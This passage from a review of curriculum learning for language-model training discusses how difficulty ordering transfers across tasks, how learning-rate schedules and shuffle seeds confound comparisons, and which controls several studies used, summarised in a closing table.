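A value of 1 means training on level $j$ helps level $i$ as much as training on $i$ directly, and a negative value means it harms level $i$. In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles kept lowering the loss on easier ones, so training could safely end on hard puzzles. In the other two tasks the transfer was much weaker, and the model needed to keep revisiting easier examples.

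The researchers built a schedule that adjusts the share of earlier levels according to this measure, and it beat the best fixed schedule by 2.6 points on Sudoku, 3.8 on iGSM and 1.2 on KodCode. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three tasks, and the researchers found the pattern after seeing which schedule won. The measure also requires gradients for every level, which take more compute than perplexity scores.

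### Controls for a fair test

A comparison of orders should give every run the same examples, number of steps and learning-rate schedule, and include a shuffled baseline. Even then, the order affects how much weight each example gets, because the learning rate usually falls during training. Under a cosine schedule without warm-up, which lowers the rate smoothly to zero, the first third of a single pass receives 61% of the total learning rate, the middle third 33% and the last third 6%. In an easy-to-hard run, the hardest third of the examples would therefore get about a tenth of the weight of the easiest third. Jia and colleagues, CAMPUS and the perplexity-difference curriculum all used cosine schedules.

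The best time to introduce high-quality data can depend on the learning-rate schedule. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes runs that raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training. This gave the best score under a schedule that holds the learning rate constant and then drops it, but scored slightly below ordinary training under a cosine schedule. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that, under schedules that lower the rate in steps, high-quality data can help most well before the end of training. A curriculum tested under only one schedule may therefore fail under another.

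A fair test also needs several seeds for the shuffled baseline. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that common optimisers, which keep a running average of past gradients, make results more sensitive to the order of examples than simpler theory predicts. Two random shuffles of the same data can differ enough to reverse a close comparison, so a curriculum's gain over the baseline has to exceed the variation between shuffled runs.

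Even when other factors are controlled, a stopping rule can leave two runs trained on different examples. Jia and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which could come at a different point in each run. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes a check for this in pretraining, in which researchers shuffled the data that a curriculum had used before its best checkpoint and retrained on it. Training on this shuffled subset beat training on the full dataset in random order, so part of the gain came from leaving out the hardest text, but training on the subset in curriculum order was better still.

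Averages over seeds can also hide a difference in reliability. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), random order matched the curriculum's best epoch at three of five training stages, but was less stable. After one epoch with random order, none of the 15 network designs the model generated worked, which never happened with the curriculum.

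The table lists which controls each study used. Equal exposure means that the model was trained on each difficulty level as often in the curriculum run as in the comparison run.

| Study | Equal exposure | Reverse order | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Yes, unless the runs stopped at different points | Yes | None shown |
| Li and colleagues (CAMPUS) | Not ensured, since an example appears in all four lists | No | Three |
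| Inamdar and colleagues | Only against the reverse order | Yes | Five |
| Zhang and colleagues (pretraining) | Yes | Yes | None shown |
| Shin and Alvarez-Melis | Yes | Yes | Ten on synthetic tasks, three on real data |
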